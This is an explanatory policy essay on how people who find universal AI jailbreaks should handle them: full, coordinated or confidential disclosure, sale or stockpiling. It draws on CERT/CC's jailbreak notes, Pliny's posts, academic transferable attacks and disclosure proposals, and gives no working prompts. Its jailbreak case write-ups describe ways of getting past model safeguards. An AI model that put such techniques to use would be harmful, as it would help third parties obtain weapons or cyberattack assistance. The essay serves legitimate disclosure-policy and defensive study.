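# Whether universal AI jailbreaks should be published, sold, withheld or stockpiled

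## What a universal jailbreak is, and what its finder can do with it

A jailbreak is a way of putting requests to an AI model so that it helps with things its developer trained it to refuse, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems. Most jailbreaks unlock very little, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests and comes close to removing the model's safeguards altogether, at least within one field. Developers therefore pay for reports of universal jailbreaks, government institutes search for them before a model's release, and people disagree about what someone who finds one should do next.

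People in software security have argued over a similar question for decades. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, and the person or organisation that discovers it (the finder) can publish it, report it, keep it quiet, sell it or save it for later use. Much of the vocabulary for handling jailbreaks comes from that debate. How much of its reasoning applies to jailbreaks depends on what a jailbreak defeats.

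### Layers of safeguards

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the Claude model it released in June 2026, describes several safety mechanisms that together make the model very difficult to misuse, though none is a perfect defence alone. A follow-up post on the model's cybersecurity protections lists four: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Access controls determine who may use which version. Anthropic gave a few partners the model underlying Fable 5, with fewer safeguards and under the name Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Anthropic's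 *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions shows that the company kept this arrangement in September. Offline monitoring analyses past use for patterns of misuse, so it comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may expose a user who keeps collecting them.

None of this closes the gap entirely. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why. A model learns from examples roughly where the line between acceptable and forbidden requests lies. Better examples make its judgements more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so it will always mistake some forbidden requests for acceptable ones. Anthropic likewise thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

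A developer can change which requests its classifiers block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this deliberate over-blocking the "safety margin". It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would affect users with innocent questions. Anthropic can also adjust the margin after launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

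### Minor, narrow and universal

The safety margin explains why some jailbreaks matter much more than others. In Anthropic's June 2026 account, a minor jailbreak gets through a blocked request that was inside the margin and very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches past the margin and unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity because an attacker usually needs more than one kind of help. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

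These definitions are useful, but a developer wrote them, and applying them requires judging which requests are harmful. Outsiders have sometimes disagreed with Anthropic's judgements. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. A separate report from researchers at Amazon described what Anthropic considered a borderline case. That report led the US government to impose the export controls that took the model offline for almost three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a standing incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a shared severity scale.

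There is also no agreed threshold for "universal". In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes his team's target as a method that reliably yields accurate, harmful help through a process of many steps, rather than a single toxic reply. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page requires only consistent success "across multiple harmful queries". OpenAI (2026), which pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, requires the technique to defeat a biosafety challenge that the company has set in advance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the areas of misuse tested.

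By that last measure, testers found many universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in the same month, mention a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A count of zero depends on the methods and budget of the search, so another search may still find a universal jailbreak.

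### Many requests, or many models

"Universal" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. A jailbreak may work for many kinds of request on one model, or it may work on many developers' models. *Toward Universal and Transferable* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, calls success across many targets universality and success across many models transferability. It describes achieving both at once against image-and-text models as an open challenge.

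The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gives a clear example of a jailbreak that works on many models. The center, which has passed vulnerability reports to software vendors since 1988, listed eight AI services on which one of the jailbreaks worked with almost identical wording, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. The number of products a jailbreak works on therefore doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

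Practitioners do confuse the two meanings. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, took an AISI finding about a jailbreak that worked on every cyber query tested and concluded that such findings are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". That conclusion needs evidence that the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, which success across queries does not provide. The difference matters to a finder because one company can deal with a jailbreak that works only on its own model. If the jailbreak transfers, a private report to one company leaves the others exposed, and that company's repair does not make publication safe.

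### Five choices, and who faces them

Full disclosure means publishing the jailbreak in usable detail without waiting for a fix. Some finders do this on social media, and it is the only choice that can't be undone.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. During the waiting period, called an embargo, those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. The CERT Coordination Center handled its two jailbreaks this way. It notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April, giving them seven weeks. It notified X, the company responsible for Grok, only on 8 April, seventeen days before publication.

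Confidentiality means the details never become public. The finder may tell nobody, or tell only the developer. OpenAI's biology programme follows the second approach, offering up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and requiring participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

A finder can also sell a jailbreak. In software, exploit brokers buy zero-days (vulnerabilities the vendor doesn't know about) and resell them, usually to governments, without telling the vendor. In a bug bounty, the developer itself pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, so the flaw goes to the party that can fix it. A bounty can amount to coordinated disclosure or to confidentiality, depending on its terms about publishing.

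Stockpiling, or holding the jailbreak for later use, is mostly a matter for states. In software, states both find and buy vulnerabilities and then have to decide whether to disclose them, which the Open Technology Institute treats as a separate policy problem. Some governments have an equities process, a formal review that weighs disclosure against keeping the flaw for the state's own use. To outsiders, a stockpiled jailbreak looks the same as one reported in confidence, but a finder who reports in confidence hopes the developer will fix the flaw, while a stockpiled jailbreak is useful only until the flaw is fixed.

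Many kinds of people and organizations face this decision. An independent researcher may have no contact inside the company and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, may have broken the developer's usage policy just by testing. Academics need to publish. Firms that test models have clients to keep, and the Amazon case shows that a finder can work for a company that is both a partner and a competitor of the developer. Developers also find jailbreaks through their own testing teams and must decide whom to tell. Governments find jailbreaks and might also buy them. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

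### How a jailbreak differs from a software vulnerability

Most AI companies do not treat jailbreaks as ordinary vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 11 mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. By contrast, policies accepted 91% of the flaws they defined by ordinary security goals, such as keeping one customer's data from another. Some of the reasons for this are better than others, and four differences between jailbreaks and ordinary vulnerabilities matter for the finder's choice.

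One way jailbreaks differ from software flaws is in who can apply the fix. When a software flaw becomes public, the vendor writes the patch, but the people who run the software can often protect themselves in the meantime by switching off a feature or filtering traffic. If a model runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can retrain it or change its classifiers. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own filters, but an attacker will then reach the model by another route. This weakens a traditional argument for full disclosure, that it lets defenders act without waiting for the vendor. It also means that fixing the model depends on the developer's willingness to act. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

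Fixes are also easier to deploy for hosted AI models than for ordinary software. A software patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw. Lawfare's *0-days, N-Days, iPhones, and Android* explains that attackers compare the patch with the old code to see what changed, and that public attack tools often include the result within a couple of days. A developer that changes a hosted model protects every user at once, without releasing a patch for attackers to study. In principle, coordinated disclosure of a jailbreak can therefore follow soon after the fix, with no extra months for slow updaters. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack this advantage because they cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

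It is much less clear how to fix a jailbreak than a software bug, which usually sits in identifiable lines of code. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) observes that repairing a machine-learning model may instead mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. If a jailbreak exploits the approximate line between what a model refuses and what it answers, blocking one version may leave close relatives working. At a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), participants worried that this "unpatchability" undermines coordinated disclosure, which normally keeps a flaw secret until the patch is ready. OpenAI (2026) leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty, which may reward unlisted flaws if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and Google has said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines.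 Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Whether a jailbreak can be fixed, and how quickly, determines when an embargo should end and how long a sold or stockpiled jailbreak keeps its value.

Finally, a software vulnerability is usually exploited to attack the people who use the software, whereas a jailbreak is carried out by the user, and any victims are third parties who may never have used the model. Google (2023) drew its bounty rules along this line, accepting attacks that change a victim's account and excluding jailbreaks "in your own session". It also kept jailbreaks out of a later AI bounty programme, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. The distinction is fair as a statement about Google's customers but a poor measure of danger, since a jailbreak that helps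 somebody make a weapon also takes place in that person's own session. It also means that the finder of a jailbreak cannot count on the usual pressure on a vendor. Customers who fear for their own data will demand a repair or leave, but the potential victims of a jailbreak have no contract to cancel. Supporters of publication can argue that public embarrassment has to supply that pressure instead. Supporters of confidentiality can reply that these same people bear the risk of publication and cannot protect themselves from it.

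### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between the five positions is about facts, chiefly whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security specialists that responsible disclosure of software flaws favours defence. For jailbreaks, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, called the balance unclear and warned that public disclosure could do harm. The answer depends partly on uplift, meaning what a jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.

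Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same jailbreak, so the cases for confidentiality and stockpiling both depend on how quickly others rediscover jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure depends on whether developers can fix a jailbreak, and how quickly. The argument over sales depends on whether higher bounties would bring developers the jailbreaks that now go elsewhere, and whether the firms that sell testing services gain more from publishing what they find or from keeping it to themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports two more questions, raised by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI, that experience with software does not settle: how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is in use, and how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between their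 models.

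## The case for publishing in full

People who want universal jailbreaks published take most of their argument from software security, where the full-disclosure movement grew out of a complaint that vendors did nothing about flaws researchers reported privately.

### The full-disclosure movement

Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, let anyone who found a software flaw describe it to all the subscribers at once, whether or not the vendor had replied. The subscribers included administrators who ran the affected software and people who wanted to break into it.

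The best-known defence of publishing in full is Bruce Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security for a general audience, says that when researchers first reported flaws privately, companies ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced flaws without giving details, but companies called the flaws "theoretical" and still didn't fix them. Companies started making repairs only once researchers published everything.

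Schneier argues that software companies have little financial reason to fix flaws, because the flaws mostly harm their users. A smart vendor therefore "treats vulnerabilities less as a software problem, and more as a PR problem", and publication makes the PR problem bad enough to act on. Schneier accepts that giving vendors advance notice is a good idea, but "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". If he is right, people who always report flaws privately depend on others who are willing to publish.

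Publication also gives users information they can act on. Schneier wanted to know about flaws before deciding what to buy. *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column by the people who wrote the security book *Hacking Exposed*, describes readers who used published attacks to convince senior managers that their company had a problem. The columnists thought this was some administrators' last hope of getting management's attention.

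Opponents of full publication have often asked for an exception in their own case. In August 2008 a Boston court temporarily stopped three students from presenting flaws they had found in the city's transit fare system. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, replied that transit authorities, locksmiths and makers of voting machines all think their own case is special, and that granting such exceptions would remove the pressure that improves security. Publication also discourages companies from promising security that depends on their ability to threaten researchers. Much of the argument about jailbreaks is over whether the risk of help with weapons or cyberattacks justifies an exception.

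Microsoft was a prominent opponent of full disclosure. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reports that Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming hackers. A later post on a Microsoft blog, *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* (2007), was milder. Its writer thought Schneier and the critic Marcus Ranum were both at least partly wrong, but agreed with Ranum that plenty of people in the field were making the problem worse.

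Some recent evidence fits Schneier's account of vendors. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The firm said that fixes were available for five flaws it had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. These were ordinary software flaws, though, and the firm may have waited for the fixes before publishing, in which case publicity did not cause them.

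### The argument applied to jailbreaks

Supporters of publication argue first that it lets other people reproduce the result, try the jailbreak on models the finder never tested, and look for the weakness behind it. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) is an example of what they might learn. It describes a weakness common to the small filters that screen requests to several commercial chatbots, and concludes that developers should put more effort into catching harmful answers. That lesson is useful to any company with a similar filter, including companies that no finder would have thought to notify.

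Publishing jailbreaks in full can also help outsiders test developers' safety claims. Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 by a hacker whom VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* identifies as Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonym of a prolific jailbreaker. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, accepted Pliny's claim and called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of a more dangerous model. Supporters of full disclosure will compare Anthropic's denial to software vendors' dismissals of security flaws as theoretical, and argue that outsiders need the whole technique to judge who is right. Publishing it would only partly settle the dispute, because anyone could check whether it produces the answers Pliny posted, but people could still disagree about whether those answers were dangerous.

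A third argument for publishing in full is fairness between developers, since a public post reaches them all on the same day. Someone who privately reports a jailbreak that works on many companies' models has to choose whom to tell first, and a developer may get a head start only because its reporting address is better known. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that organisations receiving a report do not by default pass it to others, so the finder has to contact every affected company separately, using forms that ask for different things and range from 7 to 53 fields. Publishing may lose its advantage in fairness, since Longpre and colleagues have built a form that can send one report to several developers at once.

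Finally, publication stops any one party from keeping a jailbreak to itself. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of AI flaws, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when access to the model ended in June 2026, along with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These are the vendor's own counts, in a post that also promotes its scanning tool, but if they are roughly right, 0DIN knew a good deal about these models' safeguards that the public did not. Criminals and intelligence agencies may hold collections too, and have no reason to announce them. Once a jailbreak is published, the model's developer can start work on a fix.

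### How jailbreaks are published in practice

Jailbreaks shared on social media tend to be published immediately. OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025 after running standard tests of jailbreak resistance, and launched a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny instead announced a jailbreak publicly, claiming to have obtained help with drugs, a nerve agent and malware. A supporter of publication could argue that an embargo would have achieved little because people had already downloaded the models.

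Some jailbreak posts on social media give a usable technique, but others show only what the model produced, which is not full disclosure in the strict sense. People also post for different reasons. Longpre and colleagues think confusing reporting channels partly explain why so many jailbreaks appear on social media, some of them irresponsibly in their view. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. At least some people who publish jailbreaks may have no settled view on disclosure, and might report privately if it were easier.

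Companies that sell AI security also publish jailbreaks. In 2025, HiddenLayer announced a bypass that it said worked across models from different organisations. Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy* quotes its reasons: a bypass with that reach points to a major flaw in how developers train their models, and keeping the models safe will take additional security tools. HiddenLayer sells such tools, so its second reason is also an advertisement, though that doesn't make the first one wrong.

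Academics usually publish more than the social-media posters do, and give more reasons. In July 2023, Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues published a paper that set the pattern for many later ones. It described an automated attack that carried over from one model to others. Success rates differed widely between developers' models, at 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2 (Schneier 2023, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*). Zou and colleagues told the companies before publishing but did not wait for a complete fix. In their ethics statement, they argued that the method was simple, that similar ones were already in the literature, and that any determined team would have found it anyway.

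Papers with ethics statements in this style combine coordinated disclosure, by warning developers, with full disclosure, by publishing while the flaw still works. They rely heavily on the prediction that others would find the method anyway, which authors can rarely test for their own technique.

Other people who find jailbreaks publish them because they want the industry to change course. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), David Kuszmar, whose jailbreaks worked on nearly all the major models, called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale safety research. A private report might lead one company to fix its own models, but that would not meet these demands.

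It is less clear that publication gets jailbreaks fixed. Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found many leading chatbots still vulnerable to a technique more than seven months old. Inception, one of two jailbreaks the CERT Coordination Center made public in April 2025, has lasted longer. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic marked it as resolved, but the same prompts still worked on Claude when the researcher who had reported it tried them shortly before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer later messages.

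If this account is accurate, the vendor ignored private reports, as Schneier would expect, but it also failed to act during more than eighteen months of publicity, which weakens his argument that publicity makes vendors act. The CERT Coordination Center had rated the jailbreak as low in severity and described it only in outline, so full instructions for a more serious one might have had more effect. Even so, embarrassment may not work on AI developers as it has on software vendors, particularly if the public has come to expect that every chatbot can be jailbroken.

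### Pliny's decision of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Pliny, who normally publishes, announced a new technique but said that the details would stay private for a disclosure period. Pliny reported that the technique worked on every model tested.

Pliny gave two reasons for withholding the technique: governments might respond to publication by banning models, and developers would find the technique difficult to patch. Pliny doubted that publishing it would add to the danger, so the decision did not rest on the usual argument that published techniques help attackers.

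The fear of bans had a recent basis. US export controls had taken Fable 5 offline in June, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complained at the time that officials without technical knowledge looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. 0DIN blames the suspension on Pliny's viral post about Fable 5, which conflicts with the account that a report from Amazon's researchers led to the controls. Whichever is right, by July a jailbreaker could reasonably expect an announcement to reach people who could switch a model off.

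Schneier's account of software, in which publicity hurts the vendor and so leads to a repair, leaves out this possibility. If a government responds first, everyone who uses the model may lose it, including people who use it to find and fix security flaws. The threat of a ban may give developers a stronger reason to make repairs than bad press did, but Pliny thought this technique would be hard to patch. Pressure cannot produce a quick repair that nobody knows how to make, so Pliny's two reasons are much stronger together than either is alone.

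As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record that the technique was released, that any developer confirmed it worked, or that a fix was announced. The claim that it worked on every model tested still depends on Pliny's word alone. Outsiders cannot check it because the details have been withheld, a drawback that supporters of publication would predict.

### Attackers get the recipe too

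The main objection to full disclosure is that a usable recipe reaches attackers before any fix exists, and some defenders of the practice admit this. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* tells readers to admit openly that full disclosure helps unskilled attackers, because ready-made tools turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours or days. It also warns that without full disclosure many vendors would hide flaws and avoid the expense of patching. A jailbreak can require even less skill. HiddenLayer warned that "anyone with a keyboard" could now get dangerous help from a model, and a published recipe would be available to those people.

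Supporters of publication reply that capable attackers already know the method. In *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), Schneier discusses a paper by the computer scientist Matt Blaze on a weakness in master-key locks. Locksmiths and criminals had known about the weakness for over a century, but nobody discussed it in public. The locksmiths were furious with Blaze, but the customers who had been buying the locks learned the most from his paper.

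There is some evidence that attackers have their own jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim, who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Government testers have also found universal jailbreaks within hours, and a well-funded criminal group might find them too, given more time.

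Trim's business also shows a weakness in this reply. People who pay for a tool built on a jailbroken model may be unable or unwilling to jailbreak the model themselves. A free recipe would help them even if Trim learned nothing from it. We would need evidence about actual attacks to tell how much it would help them, and whether defenders would gain more.

The comparison with locks also fails because Blaze's readers could change their locks, while a jailbreak's potential victims have no such remedy. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) considers people hacking AI systems less important than people using AI to hack other systems. A jailbreak often involves both, since an attacker gets past the model's safeguards to use it against somebody else.

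The case for publishing jailbreaks depends more on the need to pressure developers than the case for publishing software flaws did. It is strongest when a developer has ignored a report or denied a real problem. When a developer is already working on a fix, publishing the jailbreak early adds little pressure and gives attackers more time to use it.

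## The case for telling developers first and publishing later

Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep the pressure that publication puts on developers without giving attackers a working jailbreak in the meantime. The developer gets time to work on a fix but can't delay publication indefinitely, which is the main difference from a confidential report.

Telling developers first and publishing later is ordinary practice in software. Inside Privacy reports that security agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance on it in July 2026. AI companies also follow it when their models find flaws in other people's programs. Anthropic (2026), for example, tells a project's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before it publishes the details. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want AI companies to accept similar terms when an outsider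 finds a jailbreak.

### How the process works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University says its analysts triage reports from people who find flaws, checking that each flaw is real and deciding whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the staff. If they accept a report, they contact the vendor and set a publication date, typically 45 days after they first try to reach it.

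During this embargo the vendor develops and tests a fix. CERT/CC helps notify other companies whose products contain the same flaw. These companies receive the fix privately where possible, so they can be ready on the same day. The vendor and the finder see a draft of the public notice a week or two before it appears. On the agreed date CERT/CC, the vendor and the finder may each publish an account of the flaw and the remedy. CERT/CC credits the finder by name unless the finder prefers otherwise.

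The deadline normally applies whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act. A vendor that disputes the finding can't block the notice, though CERT/CC will publish its objection. Finders can also publish whenever they like, so the embargo depends on their goodwill as well as the vendor's.

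CERT/CC will probably publish sooner than 45 days if a flaw is especially serious or attackers are already using it. This part of the policy fits jailbreaks badly. Early publication helps administrators protect their own software, but publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model early would mostly inform people who want to use it. A coordinator could still announce early that a jailbreak exists, without saying how it works.

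### What CERT/CC did with two jailbreaks

A coordinator is most useful when many companies share a flaw. CERT/CC points out that N participants form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so direct conversations soon become unmanageable. A finder and eight developers would need 36 lines of communication to talk directly, but only nine if they all went through one coordinator.

CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks (VU#667211) shows how this works for AI. It credits David Kuszmar with the jailbreak called Inception and Jacob Liddle with the other. Most of the developers had slightly more than the usual 45 days' notice, but Meta had 38 days and X had even less. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but doesn't list Microsoft among the notified vendors. Even an experienced coordinator may struggle to give every developer the same notice.

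DeepSeek replied on 27 March 2025. It had decided that the model invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the finder's example, so no confidential information had leaked. It considered the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protections. The CERT Coordination Center's note gives DeepSeek's status for Inception as "not affected", but also lists DeepSeek among the services on which Inception worked.

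DeepSeek's reply deals mainly with whether the model leaked secrets, rather than the separate question of whether it gave dangerous help. DeepSeek may have been right that there was no faulty component to replace, but CERT/CC took the view that a jailbreak that works on so many services reveals a systemic weakness. A company can agree with that and still say the weakness isn't a vulnerability in its own product, so it's easy for every company to leave the problem to somebody else.

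According to the note, various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but it includes a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek. Readers can't tell from the note which services changed or whether the changes worked. CERT/CC gave the developers notice and a deadline and credited the finders, but it can't force a developer to fix anything.

### Proposals for a system built for AI

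*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal they wrote with 32 other researchers. They say many people who find flaws in AI systems never report them, or tell one developer and overlook the other affected firms. Their first remedy is a standard report that would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw violates. For harmful answers, the report would also include how often the model produces them, since the same request can get different answers on different tries.

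They also ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Finally, they propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to everyone who can help fix a flaw, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later. For sensitive flaws, the center would decide how long to delay publication and consider developers' requests for more time.

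FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, implements the standard report. Of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. But there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because merely possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, the form directs anyone who answers yes to the third question to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report. Everyone else has to complete only six of up to 30 fields. The software suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the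 finder chooses among them. By default it stores nothing, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of unfixed flaws from one place.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that finders can also send a FLARE-AI report directly to CERT/CC's case system. Staff there review the report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. Nine of the experts who advised on the design worked for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but their advice doesn't commit those companies to responding to reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

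Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to take four measures immediately:

- Narrow their non-disclosure agreements, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and can alert governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria they use to judge severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrules the expert, its leadership should sign off and the decision should count in published statistics.
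- Accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm, instead of running contests that last a month or two and cover one kind of attack.
- Share jailbreak data and remedies with one another regularly, and let the public know how much they share.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse with more authority over jailbreaks than CERT/CC has today. It would take in reports from outsiders and grade them all on one scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share remedies. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit, pay them a bounty from a fund developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

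Publishing each developer's repair times may be the most valuable part of this approach. Supporters of full disclosure rely on embarrassment to make developers act, and these figures could embarrass a slow developer without revealing how to jailbreak its model. Telling all developers at once would also address the complaint that private reporting favours whichever company hears first.

The proposals conflict over anonymity. Longpre and Appel want finders to be able to report anonymously, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check who submitters are. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but they would also discourage reports from people who broke a developer's usage policy to find the jailbreak and fear the consequences. A clearinghouse that relies on developers for funding would also have to show that it grades their models fairly.

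The executive order published by the Federal Register (2026) in June created a similarly named US government body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The order's description of the clearinghouse's work does not mention jailbreaks. According to The Record, the Treasury hosts the clearinghouse, which is called Gold Eagle. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about it were overblown.

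### Transluce's policy as a model rule

Until someone builds a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, people who find them need a rule they can apply themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce counts a weakness in safeguards as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, it could soon give malicious users meaningful help in doing concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. It says that only a small minority of weaknesses qualify, but that universal jailbreaks do. For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception and hate speech, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn developers before publishing, partly because publicity may help consumers choose safer products without helping attackers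 much.

If Transluce found a universal jailbreak in a publicly available model, it would generally tell the developer first. If it thought the jailbreak might work elsewhere, it could also tell other developers and the platforms that host their models. It would then generally publish within 60 days, and would wait longer only if the developer was making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

This rule has several exceptions. The one for information hazards lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially if nobody can patch the system. The developer may receive a fuller account than the public does. Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts it used, to protect the integrity of its evaluations. If it published them all, a developer could block those exact prompts and appear to have fixed the underlying weakness. Other exceptions cover private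 information and binding agreements, including non-disclosure agreements.

Transluce may also skip the advance warning if a developer has a record of retaliating against researchers, or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This could apply to many companies. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of those that did not. The exception gives companies a reason to protect researchers. But if Transluce used it for a universal jailbreak, the people at risk would be third parties who had no influence over the company's policy. Transluce could reduce that risk by also using the information-hazard exception to leave out the working details.

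The condition that a fix must exist is harder to apply. Developers and researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed, and a universal jailbreak with no specific remedy would not meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability. Transluce would then have to decide what to do case by case. That may be sensible, but the policy then gives the least guidance about the jailbreaks that are hardest to handle.

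### Which developers accept jailbreak reports

Coordinated disclosure also needs somebody at the developer to receive the report. Piao and colleagues, using policy data up to August 2025, found that 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%) had no disclosure channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those (27%) accepted them.

The 36% figure covers many companies that build products with AI but do not supply models. Among model providers only 8% had no channel, against 68% of data-science platforms. The biggest developers therefore usually have somewhere to send a security report, but that doesn't help if they exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes open to outsiders in August 2026:

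| Developer | Routes for reporting a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | An open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for accepted applicants |
| OpenAI | A bounty for jailbreaks related to the same weapons, for accepted applicants |
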